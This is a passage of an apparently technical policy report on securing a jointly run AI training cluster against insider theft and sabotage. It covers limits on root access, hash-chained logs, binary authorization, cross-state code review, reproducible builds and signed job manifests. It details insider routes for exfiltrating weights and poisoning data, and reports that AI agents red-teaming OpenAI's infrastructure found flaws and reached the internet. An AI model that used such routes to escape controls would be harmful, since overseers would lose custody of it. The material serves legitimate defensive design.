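Somebody also has to review the recordings. Replaying 1,560 hours of sessions at normal speed would take one person 39 weeks at 40 hours a week. On a joint cluster, the reviewer should come from a different state than the engineer and understand the engineer's work well enough to notice a disguised step, and few people who meet both requirements will want the job.

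### Replacing the login with an operation

Google's engineers try to remove the need for root sessions. Barrett and colleagues call this approach Zero Touch, and call it Zero Touch Production when it is applied to the systems that run Google's live services. People lose direct access to those systems and instead ask tools to make predictable, controlled changes. This takes extensive automation, new interfaces that are safe to expose, and an approval system that keeps working when other things fail. Barrett and colleagues describe Zero Touch as a goal Google is working towards and give no figure for how much of the work it covers.

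A narrow interface can start as a single short script. Barrett and colleagues describe delivering settings files to web servers with a login key that the server restricts to running one such script. The key's holder can do nothing else, so logging the file or its fingerprint captures the whole session. This method becomes awkward with many different operations, for which they recommend a proper service built on existing software.

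For a training cluster, one of the first candidates would be restarting a faulty host. An engineer who does this by hand logs in as root and types a few commands. The replacement is one operation, "drain and reboot this node", where a node is a host as the scheduler sees it, and it takes only the name of the node and a ticket number. It could work as follows:

1. The service checks that the ticket is open and concerns this node.
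2. It tells the scheduler to place no new work there.
3. It asks the training job to save a checkpoint and continue on a spare node.
4. It restarts the drained node from the approved copy of its software.
5. It runs a standard health test, and returns the node to the pool if the test succeeds.
6. It writes the request and the result of each step to the shared log.

| | Two-hour root login | "Drain and reboot node 417" |
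|---|---|---|
| Read the weights in the host's memory | Possible | Not possible |
| Replace the training program | Possible | Not possible |
| Switch off logging on the host | Possible | Not possible |
| Take the host out of service | Possible | Possible |
| What the co-signer knows in advance | The stated reason | The exact action |
| What the log shows afterwards | That a session took place, and perhaps a transcript | The complete action and its result |

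The one harm the operation can still do is to stop the run. If each drain pauses training for ten minutes while a spare takes over, six consecutive drains an hour would pause the run continuously, even with a limit of one node at a time. The limit therefore has to count drains per day. Barrett and colleagues recommend building such a rate limiter separately from the tool it restrains, so that one programming error is unlikely to disable both, and they list reboots among the tasks it can control. With a reliable limit, the partners might let each state drain two nodes a day without a co-signer. At worst, this would lose 20 minutes of training per state each day, and the approvers could focus on more important requests.

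The service behind the operation needs its own root-like powers and has them all the time. Anyone who can change its code gains those powers, so the partners need to control that code at least as strictly as the engineers' logins.

Unusual faults will still need a person to repair them. For these, Barrett and colleagues suggest a proxy, a monitored intermediate machine where a peer may have to approve each command. The proxy can also block dangerous commands, limit the rate of commands and restrict the administrator to the relevant machines. The administrator's own computer may have no internet access. If each approval takes 90 seconds, a two-hour repair that needs 60 commands will take three and a half hours.

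That delay is tolerable if it is rare. If narrow operations replaced 12 of the 15 weekly root sessions, the remaining three would add up to 312 hours a year, which one reviewer could replay in about eight weeks. The partners can use the ticket numbers on past grants to decide which operations to build first.

### A log that no state can rewrite

Each partner state holds its own copy of the shared log, so nobody can erase an entry from every copy. But all the entries come from a log server on the cluster, which the host state's staff can probably reach. They could send state B a history with one request missing and send state C the full version, and both copies would look complete. The usual defence is to link the entries so that a short number identifies the whole history. This method comes from general cryptographic practice, not from the AI companies' documents.

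In a hash chain, the server calculates a fingerprint for each new entry from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it. If eᵢ is the i-th entry and H is the hash function, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

starting from an agreed value h₀. Suppose the log has 5,000 entries and someone alters the third. This changes h₃, which changes h₄, and so on up to h₅₀₀₀. The latest fingerprint is called the head of the log. It is typically 32 bytes long, and any difference in the entries or their order produces a different head.

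The log server signs each head together with the number of entries and the time, and sends it to every state. States B and C then compare heads over a channel that the host state doesn't control. A head is 64 characters when written out, so they could do this by telephone. If B has received 5,000 entries and C has received 5,003, C calculates its head at entry 5,000 and compares that. Two different signed heads for the same number of entries prove that someone with the server's key has issued two histories. B can show them to any third party as proof, because B could not have forged the server's signature.

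The host could also send B nothing and blame a broken cable. The server should therefore issue a signed head every minute, even when nothing has happened, so that B can treat a missing head as an alarm. A false history can go unnoticed until the states next compare heads, so with hourly comparisons B could be misled for up to an hour.

A Merkle tree serves the same purpose and makes it cheap to check a single entry. The server hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, which becomes the head. For four entries the head is

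H( H(H(e₁), H(e₂)), H(H(e₃), H(e₄)) ).

To prove that e₃ is in the log, the server supplies only H(e₄) and the combined hash of the first two entries. Anyone who has e₃ and the signed head can calculate the rest. In a log of a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged. Public logs of website certificates work this way, and major web browsers reject most certificates that lack evidence of logging.

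A hash chain is enough for states that keep the full log. A hash tree is more useful for machines on the cluster, which cannot store the full log but could require proof that a request is in it before acting. A storage server might require a tree head signed by two foreign states as well as the log server. It would then replace a checkpoint only after both states had received the request, but either state could block the replacement by not signing. One foreign signature may therefore be enough for urgent repairs.

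The path the copies take out of the cluster is also a security risk. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI reduced its training systems' connections to the internet after the Hugging Face break-in but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. When OpenAI set AI agents to attack these services, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of them and used these to gain limited internet access. The company has since patched the software and tightened the network restrictions.

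A joint project could send its log in fixed-size records through a one-way link, hardware that physically cannot carry data back into the cluster. An insider could still hide data in the records, but at 10,000 one-kilobyte records a day, smuggling out four terabytes of weights would take about 1,100 years. A password or cryptographic key would fit in a single record, so the format should allow as little free text as possible.

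### Actions that never reach the log

Matching heads prove that two states of the log hold the same entries in the same order, and the signatures inside an entry prove that particular keys approved a particular request. Neither proves that the co-signer understood what she signed or that the entry is true, since a compromised server can report a successful repair that never took place. Most importantly, nothing in the log can prove that the log is complete.

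An insider with root access who can stop the machine from writing an entry doesn't need to break the hash chain. Barrett and colleagues include the ability to reduce logging among the powers of infrastructure access. Someone who uses the management controller to start a host from a different copy of its operating system may not trigger any logging. Every head will still match because every state received the same incomplete history.

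The partners can look for unlogged actions by comparing the log with traces those actions leave elsewhere. A reboot interrupts the training job, so the scheduler's records should show a gap. If the log includes each checkpoint's fingerprint when the run saves it and again when the run loads it, secretly replacing the checkpoint in between produces two fingerprints that don't match. These comparisons work only if different people control the two records, because an administrator who runs both the scheduler and the log server can make them agree.

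Copying is much harder to detect this way, because reading a file leaves it unchanged. The best remaining evidence is the volume of traffic leaving the cluster, but a thief can keep that low by copying slowly, or avoid the network altogether with physical access to the machines.

A central audit team could also add hidden alarms, extra recorded events that few people know about, as Barrett and colleagues suggest. On a joint cluster, a hidden alarm in the software would mean one state was running code the others had not reviewed, which the controls should prevent. Decoys avoid this problem because they are data rather than code. Anthropic uses honeypots, fake targets that no honest user has a reason to touch, to detect intruders. Each partner state could place a few false checkpoints in storage and ask for an alert whenever anyone opens one. These would work better against outsiders than against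 storage administrators, who can see which checkpoints the training run loads.

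## Binary authorization of software and configuration changes

Limits on root access apply to people, but programs account for most access to a model's weights. The training program keeps the weights in memory for weeks, and another program reads all of them whenever it saves a checkpoint. An engineer who is not allowed to open a checkpoint may still be able to edit the program that writes it. By adding three lines, he could make it save a second copy in a folder he can read. No co-signer sees a request because he never requests access to the weights, and the log records only the program's usual activity.

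Binary authorization closes this gap by checking at deployment, when software goes into service, that only reviewed software built in a trusted way may run under a given identity. A binary is a compiled program, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. The best-documented system is Google's Binary Authorization for Borg, or BAB. Borg is Google's cluster manager, which assigns programs to machines much as a job scheduler does on a training cluster. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Google launches more than four billion containers a week, each a package that holds a program and the other files it needs to run.

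### One change on its way into service

Google last updated its description of BAB in May 2024. A change that goes through the system might start with an engineer who wants a program that reads users' photos to make smaller previews.

An engineer who wants to change a photo program at Google first submits her change to the company's central code repository. At least one other engineer must approve it, and the program's owners must also agree to it. Most of Google's source code is in this repository, so one review rule covers most of its software.

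Google's build system then compiles the code in a locked-down environment, separate from the engineers who request builds. Each build also produces provenance, a signed record of how the program was built. It lists the source code, the other software used, all the build settings and the hash of the finished program. An investigator can use this record to trace the program back to human-readable code.

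The finished program goes into a container, and the engineer submits a job to Borg. The job's configuration specifies the container, the settings to run it with, and a service identity, which is the account the program uses when it requests data from other services. Only the staff who run the photo service can start or change jobs under its identity.

Before Borg starts the job, its central controller consults BAB, which compares the job with the policy that the service's owners have written for this identity. Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues, in *Deploying Code*, a chapter of a Google book on secure systems, divide such a decision into three checks. If f is the program file, P its provenance, k the build system's public key and h(P) the program hash recorded in P, the job may start only if

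1. the signature on P is valid under k,
2. H(f) = h(P), and
3. P satisfies every rule in the policy.

Without the second check, an attacker could attach the genuine record of a good program to a bad one. If all three checks pass, the controller issues the job's cryptographic credentials and starts it. Google applies these checks even when the person who submits the job is authorized to run the service.

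A running job can also violate policy because the owners tightened the policy after it started or because someone launched it through the emergency override. BAB therefore compares running jobs with the current policies at least once a day and notifies the service's owners of any violation, which they must then act on. On a joint cluster, the owners may have caused the violation, so the alert should go to every partner state. The check should also run more often, since a thief might be able to copy the weights in less than a day.

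### Credentials only for reviewed code

If BAB only blocked launches, an attacker with root access to a host could bypass it by starting a program by hand, without going through the scheduler. Spradlin and colleagues recommend that worker machines accept jobs only from the central controller, but someone with root access can probably change that setting.

Google withholds credentials from unreviewed programs. An engineer who adds three unreviewed lines to a program can compile it and perhaps even start it, but it cannot read a checkpoint from a storage service that requires credentials. Google describes this as a move from job identity to code identity. Under job identity, a storage service that trusts the name "checkpoint-writer" in effect trusts everyone who can run a program under that name. Under code identity, it trusts specific reviewed code, which nobody can alter without approval.

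Binary authorization protects data that a program has to request from another machine. It does not protect weights already in a host's memory, which anyone with root access to that host may be able to read. Such a person might also copy an approved job's credentials and use them from another program. Binary authorization therefore depends on limits on root access, and those limits achieve little if an engineer subject to them can change the software instead.

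The central controller is a weak point for a joint project, because whoever controls its signing key can give credentials to any program. Two controllers run by different partner states could each check the job and sign its credentials, and the storage servers could require both signatures. Google has no reason to do this, since it runs all its controllers itself.

### The default policy and its exceptions

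A BAB policy applies to an identity, so the same program can have strict rules in one service and lenient ones in another. Google applies three rules unless the owners have a reason to use something else. The last column of the table gives a training-cluster example for each.

| Default rule | What Google requires | A job that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Code is auditable | Provenance leads back to readable source code, which Google keeps for at least 18 months | A program of unknown origin |
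| Code is submitted | The build used a specified place in the repository, which generally means that the code has passed review | An engineer's private version of the checkpoint program |
| Configuration is submitted | The job's settings have gone through the same review as code | The approved checkpoint program with a new destination folder |

The configuration rule matters as much as the other two. If the destination folder is a setting, the engineer can change it without touching the code. Build settings are just as powerful. Spradlin and colleagues mention an option in GCC, a widely used compiler, that lets the person starting a build redefine parts of the program and so change its behaviour completely. They observe that few organizations review settings as strictly as code. Engineers who would never deploy a privately modified program may deploy an unreviewed setting without hesitation.

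Every service on Borg must have a policy, but the policy can be lenient. If a service has no access to sensitive data, its owners may require only that its code be auditable, or may turn BAB off. In rare cases, the owners of a service with sensitive data can get approval to do the same. Owners with a good enough reason can also opt out of the block at launch, which leaves the later check as the service's only control. Google uses other controls for some machine-learning code that changes too quickly to review before each run.

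On a joint cluster, any of these exceptions could let a single state bypass the policy. An exception should need approval from as many states as the rule it suspends, and it should expire. The partners could also avoid some exceptions by enforcing the policy from the first day. Lees and Chuvakin write that Google began by reporting violations without blocking them, and found that its operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now does this only briefly before it starts to block. The partners could more easily do the same on a new cluster, because it has little old software to accommodate.

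### The public standard that grew out of BAB

Google's *Introducing SLSA, an End-to-End Framework for Supply Chain Integrity* (2021) proposed a public version of these ideas. Google modelled SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) on BAB, which it had used for more than eight years. SLSA adopted BAB's signed provenance and automatic checks of provenance against a policy. The highest of its four levels also required two people to review every change.

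SLSA version 1.0 dropped the rules on source code in 2023 to concentrate on builds. Version 1.2 brought them back in November 2025 as a track separate from builds (SLSA, 2025). The build track now has three levels. At the first, provenance exists but is easy to forge. At the second, a hosted build platform signs it. At the third, the platform also prevents builds from influencing one another and from accessing its signing key.

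Two-person review is now SLSA's fourth and highest level for source code. Its *Source* requirements call for two trusted people to agree to each change to a protected branch, the line of development from which releases come. They can be the author and one reviewer, or two reviewers. If the author edits the change during the review, the reviewers must look at the new version too. An approval given in one repository doesn't carry over to another, which stops an attacker from getting approval from a friendly reviewer elsewhere and reusing it.

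SLSA defines trusted persons as humans, but it allows an organization to exempt a "trusted robot", such as a tool that updates software libraries, if no single person acting alone can influence its identity and code. SLSA's threat analysis is stricter and recommends that two people review even a robot's changes. It also advises organizations to remove exceptions from their review rules. In one of its examples, a project exempts documentation files, and an attacker submits a malicious program named "help.md". The stricter approach is safer for a joint cluster, because a single state may be able to gain control of a robot secretly.

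The two-person requirement would not stop two reviewers acting under orders from the same government. SLSA states that it does not currently address collusion between trusted people, harmful code disguised as harmless code, or reviewers who approve without reading. An organization can require additional or more senior reviewers, but according to SLSA the returns are likely to diminish. The framework also assumes that users trust the organization that produces their software. Each partner state would both produce and use the cluster's software, and would have only limited trust in the other producers.

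### How Anthropic reviews code

In May 2025, Anthropic described the controls on code changes that form part of its ASL-3 safeguards. They apply to repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure. Some changes need additional reviews, and designated teams own the most critical parts of the code. Every commit (a recorded change to the code) must be cryptographically signed. Anthropic also checks signatures in its build pipeline using the SLSA framework, but did not say which SLSA level it meets.

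A signed commit shows whose key signed the change, which makes it harder to falsely attribute a change to a colleague. It does not show whether the change is harmless. On a joint cluster, signatures would be more useful if reviewers signed as well as authors, each with a key from their own state, so that the host's repository administrators could not forge a foreign approval.

Anthropic also uses its AI model Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. For example, Claude helps review small updates to changes that reviewers have already approved. The company says it does this to maintain productivity and reports that the controls as a whole have not slowed engineering significantly. It has not published figures on what Claude catches or misses.

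Relaxing review of small updates made after approval is risky because an attacker can submit a harmless change, wait for approval and then add a harmful line. SLSA therefore requires review of the final version. It is unclear from Anthropic's description whether a person must still approve the update after Claude has looked at it. Under SLSA's highest source level, Claude could assist a human reviewer but could not count as one of the two required people.

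Partner states could use AI review more safely to supplement human review than to replace it. Each state could run every change through a model it controls and send anything suspicious to its own engineers. A single shared model would be less reassuring, because the state that trains or hosts it might train it to ignore certain changes. Even separate models may miss the same disguised flaw if they were trained on similar data.

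### A reviewer from another state

The cross-state rule requires each code change to be approved by at least one reviewer who answers to a different partner state than the author. If the rule covered every change, and the project made 300 changes a day that each took 20 minutes to review carefully, foreign reviewers would spend 100 hours a day on them. If it covered only sensitive changes, and these were one in ten, reviews would take ten hours a day, which two or three people could manage.

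Some sensitive items are obvious, such as a folder called "checkpoints", but others are easy to miss. A program's parts normally share its memory, so a small library that draws progress charts can read the weights if the training program loads it. The list of sensitive items should therefore include everything that goes into a program with access to the weights. Provenance helps identify these components because it records the sources and libraries behind each program. The partners can shorten the list by moving chart drawing and similar tasks into separate programs that never receive the weights.

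The list of sensitive paths also includes other things an attacker would want to change. Code that writes logs, verifies approvals or restarts machines needs a foreign reviewer even though it never reads the weights. Build instructions, job settings and the list itself need one too.

SLSA allows a rule of this kind, because an organization can define its own properties and have the repository attach them to the signed record of each version. The partners could define one that means "a reviewer from another state approved every sensitive change", and the deployment policy could then reject versions without it. The record would still come from the repository's administrators, who would usually belong to one state. SLSA gives the example of an employee of a code-hosting company who sends a malicious version of the source to one build system and the normal version to everyone else. Each state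 should therefore keep its own copy of the repository and compare the identifiers of new versions with the other states. In Git, the most common system for storing source code, this identifier is a hash that covers the entire source tree, so two states with the same identifier have the same code.

A foreign reviewer has a reason to look for hidden flaws but may not find them. The Linux kernel provides some evidence of this. In an incident that Google cites, a researcher deliberately submitted flawed changes, and two-person review caught most of the flaws but not all.

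A patient state can exploit that gap by trying repeatedly. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten disguised flaws, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The attempts that are caught will look like ordinary programming errors, and the author can apologize for them. The partners should therefore count serious flaws by author and by state over many months. A state with an unusually high number may just have less experienced engineers, but its changes would still deserve a second foreign reviewer.

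### The same program from three build servers

Code review protects the source code, but the cluster runs the compiled program, which can be altered during the build. Attackers did this to the software company SolarWinds by compromising its build platform and installing an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build. If the platform signs provenance for such a program, the record still names the correct source code and the signature is valid.

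Google relies on a single trusted build service for its internal software. On a joint cluster, one state's staff would probably run that service, and they could insert malicious code during the build, as the SolarWinds attackers did. Spradlin and colleagues describe two alternatives. The machine that checks a program can recompile the source and compare the results, or it can rely on a quorum of independent rebuilders. Recompiling at launch is usually too slow, because builds take minutes or hours and the decision often has to be made in milliseconds. Rebuilders instead compile each new version in advance and publish the hash. The open-source operating system Debian uses this model.

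Both arrangements need reproducible builds, in which the same source, tools and settings always produce a bit-for-bit identical file. Ordinary builds often differ even without tampering, because a compiler may write the time or a folder name into the program, or process files in a different order on each machine. The project has to remove these differences first and pin the exact version of every tool.

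SLSA doesn't require independent rebuilding, partly because the owner of secret code would have to either show it to several outside rebuilders, which is often unacceptable, or develop several build systems in-house, which is likely to be too expensive. Partner states that review one another's code have already accepted most of the disclosure this would involve. Each would still have to pay for its own build system, but this would probably cost little compared with a training cluster.

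A comparison might work as follows for states A, B and C, with A as the host. Reviewers from all three have approved version 212 of the checkpoint program, and the source code is clean. However, someone has compromised A's build server, which now adds the three lines that save a second copy of the weights. Each state compiles version 212 on its own server, signs the result and writes it to the shared log.

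| Build server | Source version | Start of the program's hash | Matching builds, including its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 212 | e91c | 1 |
| State B | 212 | 7f3a | 2 |
| State C | 212 | 7f3a | 2 |

The deployment policy requires matching hashes from at least two states. A's program has only one signature for its hash, so it receives no credentials. The program that B and C built meets the requirement, so the project can deploy it the same day while the partners examine A's server. If only A had compiled the program, the altered version would have passed every check in the default policy.

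The mismatch proves that the builds differed, but not that A is at fault. B and C might have used the same compromised compiler while A used a clean one. To find out which build was compromised, the partners can look for the first difference between the builds' intermediate files, then inspect the machine instructions there. In this example they would find extra instructions in the code that writes checkpoints.

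As with approvals, a higher threshold guards against more conspiracies but makes work easier to block. Requiring two matching builds out of three protects against one compromised server, whether it produces an altered program or fails to produce a good one. Requiring all three would also protect C against A and B acting together, but then any state could block an update by publishing a false hash. Requiring all three may be acceptable for the few programs that handle the weights, because training can usually continue on the old version while the partners resolve the dispute, but it would be a poor rule for urgent security fixes.

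False alarms could ruin the scheme. If the project builds 50 programs a day and 2% of builds differ for harmless reasons, the partners will see about one false mismatch a day. Engineers would soon treat mismatches as a nuisance and look for ways around the check.

The build servers must also be independent of one another. SLSA warns that if they all run the same pipeline software, an attacker can use a single flaw to compromise them all. The partners cannot remove this risk entirely, because they normally need the same compiler to produce identical programs. But they can use different machines, administrators and pipeline software, and they can review the compiler's source code and build it themselves.

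### Changes that the check cannot judge

Independent builds do not protect against harmful code that is already in the source. Such code is most likely to be in third-party libraries, since training software typically depends on many of them. When Google imports third-party code, it verifies that the change is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version, but it often doesn't have the same review controls for every change that outside developers have made. An attacker exploited this kind of trust in the event-stream library by adding a harmless dependency and later updating that dependency with malicious behaviour. If such an update reaches the joint project's repository, all three build servers will compile it and produce matching hashes.

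SLSA's track for dependencies is still a draft. Its first level requires an inventory of outside software, and its second requires a controlled route for bringing that software into the project. The third level blocks ways around this route and isolates the signing system from the imported code. Each organization chooses its own security scans and waiting periods. A joint project could divide its outside libraries among the partner states for review and delay routine updates by a few weeks, so that others have time to discover an attack. Closed software from a chip maker is harder to deal with because the partners can confirm that they all received the same file, but cannot rebuild it without the source code.

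Another gap is that the build machines themselves may be compromised. SLSA's track for build environments, also a draft, would use hardware to measure a build machine's starting state, which would then be compared with known good values. The same concern applies to every machine on the cluster, since firmware below the container can alter an approved program after the check.

An attacker can also change the policy instead of the program. SLSA describes a policy that accepts code only from a repository called "good/my-package". The attacker edits it to accept "evil/my-package" too, builds from there, and passes the check with genuine provenance. SLSA's remedy is two-person review of the policy, and Google likewise treats a policy change as a code change that needs review. On a joint cluster, this policy needs the same protection as the quorum policy, so that no state can weaken it alone. Lees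 and Chuvakin recommend keeping the policy, the list of parties whose signatures count, and the signatures themselves in separate projects, so that different people control them. The partners could put each project under a different state's control.

Finally, an approved program can do harm because of the data it reads. A training program that passes every check can still produce a sabotaged model if someone has altered its training data or starting checkpoint. Python's pickle format, which many machine-learning tools have used for checkpoints, allows a file to run commands on the machine that loads it. A storage administrator who replaces such a checkpoint can run unreviewed code under the identity of an approved program.

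The partners can rule out file formats that can carry commands. They can also list the hash of each dataset and starting checkpoint in the job's configuration, which is reviewed with the other settings. The training program would reject any file whose hash doesn't match. This prevents anyone from swapping a file after review, but the reviewers still have to judge whether the original data is safe, and they can't read all of a training set that contains trillions of words.

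## Approving the launch of training jobs

Reviewed code and checked data can still produce a harmful training run if someone combines them in the wrong way. An engineer could point the approved training program at an older, unfiltered dataset, or set it to save checkpoints in a folder that his own ministry can read. These choices take effect when he launches the job, so on a joint cluster the launch needs its own approval.

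RAND's baseline security controls for AI systems include a rule that only authorized users may start or modify model training. The rule grants this permission by role and does not require a second approver, so any authorized user could launch a run alone.

### What a co-signer approves

A job manifest is a file listing everything that determines what a job will do. On a joint cluster, it would add the data and the starting checkpoint to a job configuration like Borg's. The hashes in the sample below are invented and shortened to four characters.

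| Field | Sample entry | What the requester could do if the approval left it open |
|---|---|---|
| Software image hash | 5b20 | Run an altered training program |
| Configuration hash | c94e | Change how the model learns |
| Dataset manifest hash | 81d6 | Add poisoned documents |
| Starting checkpoint hash | 2ea7 | Continue from an altered model |
| Number of machines | 2,000 hosts from the main pool | Take machines away from other work |
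| Output location | Checkpoint store, run 9 | Save the weights where he can copy them |
| Network access | None outside the cluster | Send data out |
| Identity | Run 9 trainer | Gain access to data that nobody considered |

The dataset manifest is a separate list of every data file and its hash, along with each source's share of the training mix. A single hash of the manifest therefore identifies the whole dataset.

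The co-signer's device calculates a hash of the complete job manifest, say d417, and signs it. If the engineer then replaces one document in the dataset, the dataset manifest's hash changes from 81d6 to 3f0b, which changes the job manifest's hash from d417 to a92e. The scheduler will not start the job because the signature covers d417. If the engineer left the old dataset hash in the job manifest to keep the signature valid, the training program would reject the data because its hash would not match the one in the manifest.

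The approval protects only what the manifest contains. If the scheduler fills empty fields with default values, whoever sets the defaults controls part of the job. The scheduler should therefore reject any manifest with an empty or unrecognized field.

Settings can also change while a job is running. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's engineers turned on extra diagnostic recording during a live run without restarting the job or releasing new code. This helps them find faults, but on a joint cluster someone could use the same channel to alter a run after everyone has signed. The manifest should name the few settings that may change this way, and the job should ignore changes to any others.

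A co-signer can't judge a manifest by reading a column of hashes, so her device should compare it with the last approved one and show her the differences, for example that 412 of 90,000 data files are new and nothing else has changed. Such changes are normal during training. During the Llama 3 run, Meta raised the share of non-English text and mathematics, added newer web pages, and used less of the data it had found to be lower quality. Each adjustment would need a new signature under this scheme, which seems right because the data mix shapes the model. The workload would be small, since Meta counted 47 planned interruptions in 54 days, including automated maintenance as well as changes to data and configuration.

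### Code that changes too fast to review

Small experiments are much harder to approve one at a time. A researcher may edit a program, run it for ten minutes, look at the result and edit the program again, dozens of times a day. Google acknowledges that human review before deployment does not suit the iterative development of machine-learning code or high-frequency data analysis. It uses "alternative controls" in these cases but does not describe them.

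Some of these controls may resemble Google's general rules, which are less strict for jobs without access to sensitive data. Google also keeps the source of auditable code even if the engineer never submits it to the main repository. An engineer could therefore run an unreviewed experiment without access to sensitive data, and there would still be a record of the exact code. It is a guess that Google handles machine-learning code this way.

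OpenAI said in August 2026 that it now requires stronger isolation in its research environments for any workload that runs untrusted code, including code written by a model. The same applies to software that could be compromised while it processes a model's output. OpenAI also designed its network controls so that compromising one workload should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

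One company can leave its compensating controls unpublished because its own security staff know what they are. A partner state would have no reason to accept an exception unless it knew what replaced the review and could test it.

### Approval according to what a job can reach

One workable approach is to base how strict approval is on what the job's identity can read and change. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues applies this idea to the layout of the network. It proposes Weight Enclaves, isolated parts of the network for all work that needs direct access to the protected models, including training, running the models, fine-tuning, and research into their inner workings. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there. The draft bans interactive coding in the enclaves, so a researcher could not try out commands on the weights. Hardware limits how much data can leave, which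 is meant to make copying the weights impractically slow even if nobody notices the attempt.

The wider network outside the enclaves may run code that humans have not fully reviewed. In the draft, this applies particularly to automated AI research, in which models write and run their own experiments. These experiments run in confined machines with few privileges. The wider network is cut off from all outside networks, so unreviewed code has no direct route to the internet.

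Thiergart and colleagues wrote this for a single organization. An adaptation for partner states might look like this:

| What the job's identity can reach | Approval |
|---|---|
| Test data and small models, with no outside connection | None, but the scheduler records the code and settings |
| Places where it can write data or code that later jobs will use | A co-signer from another state before any later job uses the output |
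| Weights or checkpoints of the main model | A co-signer from another state before launch, and only tested, signed code |

The middle row matters because a job can do harm without reading any weights. An unreviewed program that filters web pages in the research network could leave in a thousand poisoned pages. If the main run later trains on the filter's output, the program has influenced the model from outside the enclave. Checking the dataset's hash would not reveal the poisoning, because the hash would match the poisoned data. The co-signer should therefore ask which program produced a dataset, and a foreign team should rerun that program from reviewed code before the data enters the enclave.

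Approved jobs can also be harmful in combination. One job might write a temporary copy of a checkpoint, and another might compress and export everything in the temporary folder. A co-signer who saw only one of these requests could think it harmless. Thiergart and colleagues describe a version of this problem inside accelerators, where someone chains permitted operations to leak data. They suggest, among other remedies, that firmware allow only approved sequences of operations. For whole jobs, a simpler defence is to give each job its own output location and require a new approval before another identity can read it.

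In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and many of the tasks involve writing and running code. The manifest can specify the exact training program, but nobody can review code that the model has yet to write. Under the enclave rules, that code could not run next to the weights, so the project would have to split the job in two, with the trainer in the enclave and the model's code in confined machines outside. Only text would cross between them, and text is tiny compared with the weights. Each half would need its own manifest and identity.

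Moving existing work into such a structure is slow. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) traces the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to a cybersecurity evaluation. After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one by one before letting them resume. It applied the strictest safeguards to cyber-related work and to workloads involving Astra, a model in development that OpenAI believed might have a critical level of cyber capability. A significant number of workloads were still on hold on 18 August. A joint project can avoid much of this disruption by setting up the separation before its researchers arrive.

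### An envelope of permitted settings

The other arrangement, an approval envelope, reduces the number of signatures. The envelope is a signed list of the values each manifest field may take. A job starts without a new signature if every field's value is on the list.

Envelopes suit work in which the code stays the same and a few numbers vary. A team might compare five learning rates (how strongly each step changes the model), four batch sizes (how much data each step uses) and three random seeds (which fix the program's random choices), which takes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 jobs. With an envelope, a foreign co-signer reads one request instead of 60. The envelope would fix the software, data, output location, network access and identity exactly, and leave only the three numbers open.

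Approval can also cover planned changes during a long run. Meta started training Llama 3 with batches of four million tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides text, and later doubled the batch size twice. Near the end, it took six stages to lengthen the passages the model could process, and checked before each increase whether the model had adapted to the last. Partner states could sign the whole schedule at the start, including the test the model must pass before each stage.

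How much protection remains depends on how wide the envelope is. "Any reviewed program on any approved dataset" would be close to a standing privilege. Three limits would help:

- The open fields should accept only numbers within a range or choices from a fixed list. A free-text field could carry a file path or a command.
- The envelope should have an expiry date and a total budget of machine-hours. Otherwise a requester could submit thousands of permitted jobs and crowd out the main run.
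- The scheduler should count the machines that all jobs under the envelope use at the same time, because a limit on each job does not restrict their total.

Someone who can choose any number of random seeds can train many versions of a model and keep the one whose behaviour they prefer. The co-signers should therefore fix the list of seeds in advance and require the log to show every result.

Envelopes will become more attractive as AI helps people write code faster. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Projects with overloaded reviewers will face pressure to widen their envelopes, so changing an envelope should require the same signatures as creating one.

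### Restarts without a new signature

A large training run stops many times before it finishes. In 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 accelerators, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, or 8.6 a day. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about 78% of them due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and automation handled the rest. If each restart had waited ten minutes for a foreign signature, the run would have lost 86 minutes a day, about 6% of its time.

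More recent clusters are larger and fail more often. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on faster recovery, cites *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) for a failure about every 18 minutes, or about 80 a day, on clusters of roughly 100,000 accelerators. Each recovery stalls the whole job for about ten minutes. No human approval process could keep up with this rate, and co-signers who received 80 routine requests a day would soon stop reading them.

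The approval should cover the whole training run rather than each start of the program. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operational study of a cluster with 504 accelerators, supports this on engineering grounds. Container management software is normally designed for short-lived, stateless programs, whereas training needs a session that tracks its checkpoints and continues when a container restarts, and an approval signature can be attached to that session.

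To restart safely, the machines must know that they are continuing the same run. A checkpoint contains the model's parameters, the state of the optimizer (the procedure that updates them) and the random seeds, according to *MoFa* (2025), a study of training performance. Changing any of these could change the result. The project can link the checkpoints in the same way as entries in the shared log. If M is the approved manifest, Wᵢ the i-th checkpoint and nᵢ the training step at which the job saved it, then its link in the chain is

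cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, H(M), nᵢ, H(Wᵢ)).

The chain begins with c₀ = H(W₀), the starting checkpoint hash in the manifest. The job signs each link with its own credentials and writes it to the shared log together with H(Wᵢ). After a failure, the scheduler restarts the job without a new signature if

1. the manifest is the one that the co-signers approved, and the approval is still valid,
2. the checkpoint matches the newest link in the log, and
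3. no other copy of the job is running.

If a storage administrator replaces checkpoint 41 with an altered model, the file no longer matches H(W₄₁), and the restart fails. The administrator cannot add a matching link to the chain because he doesn't have the job's credentials. The third condition stops someone from using the same approval to start a secret second run from a genuine checkpoint. If a second copy started anyway and logged its work, the chain would show two different successors to the same link.

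The newest checkpoint is sometimes damaged, so the scheduler might also accept the one before it. Going back further should require a signature. Otherwise an insider could keep the run from ever finishing by repeatedly rewinding it to an old but genuine checkpoint.

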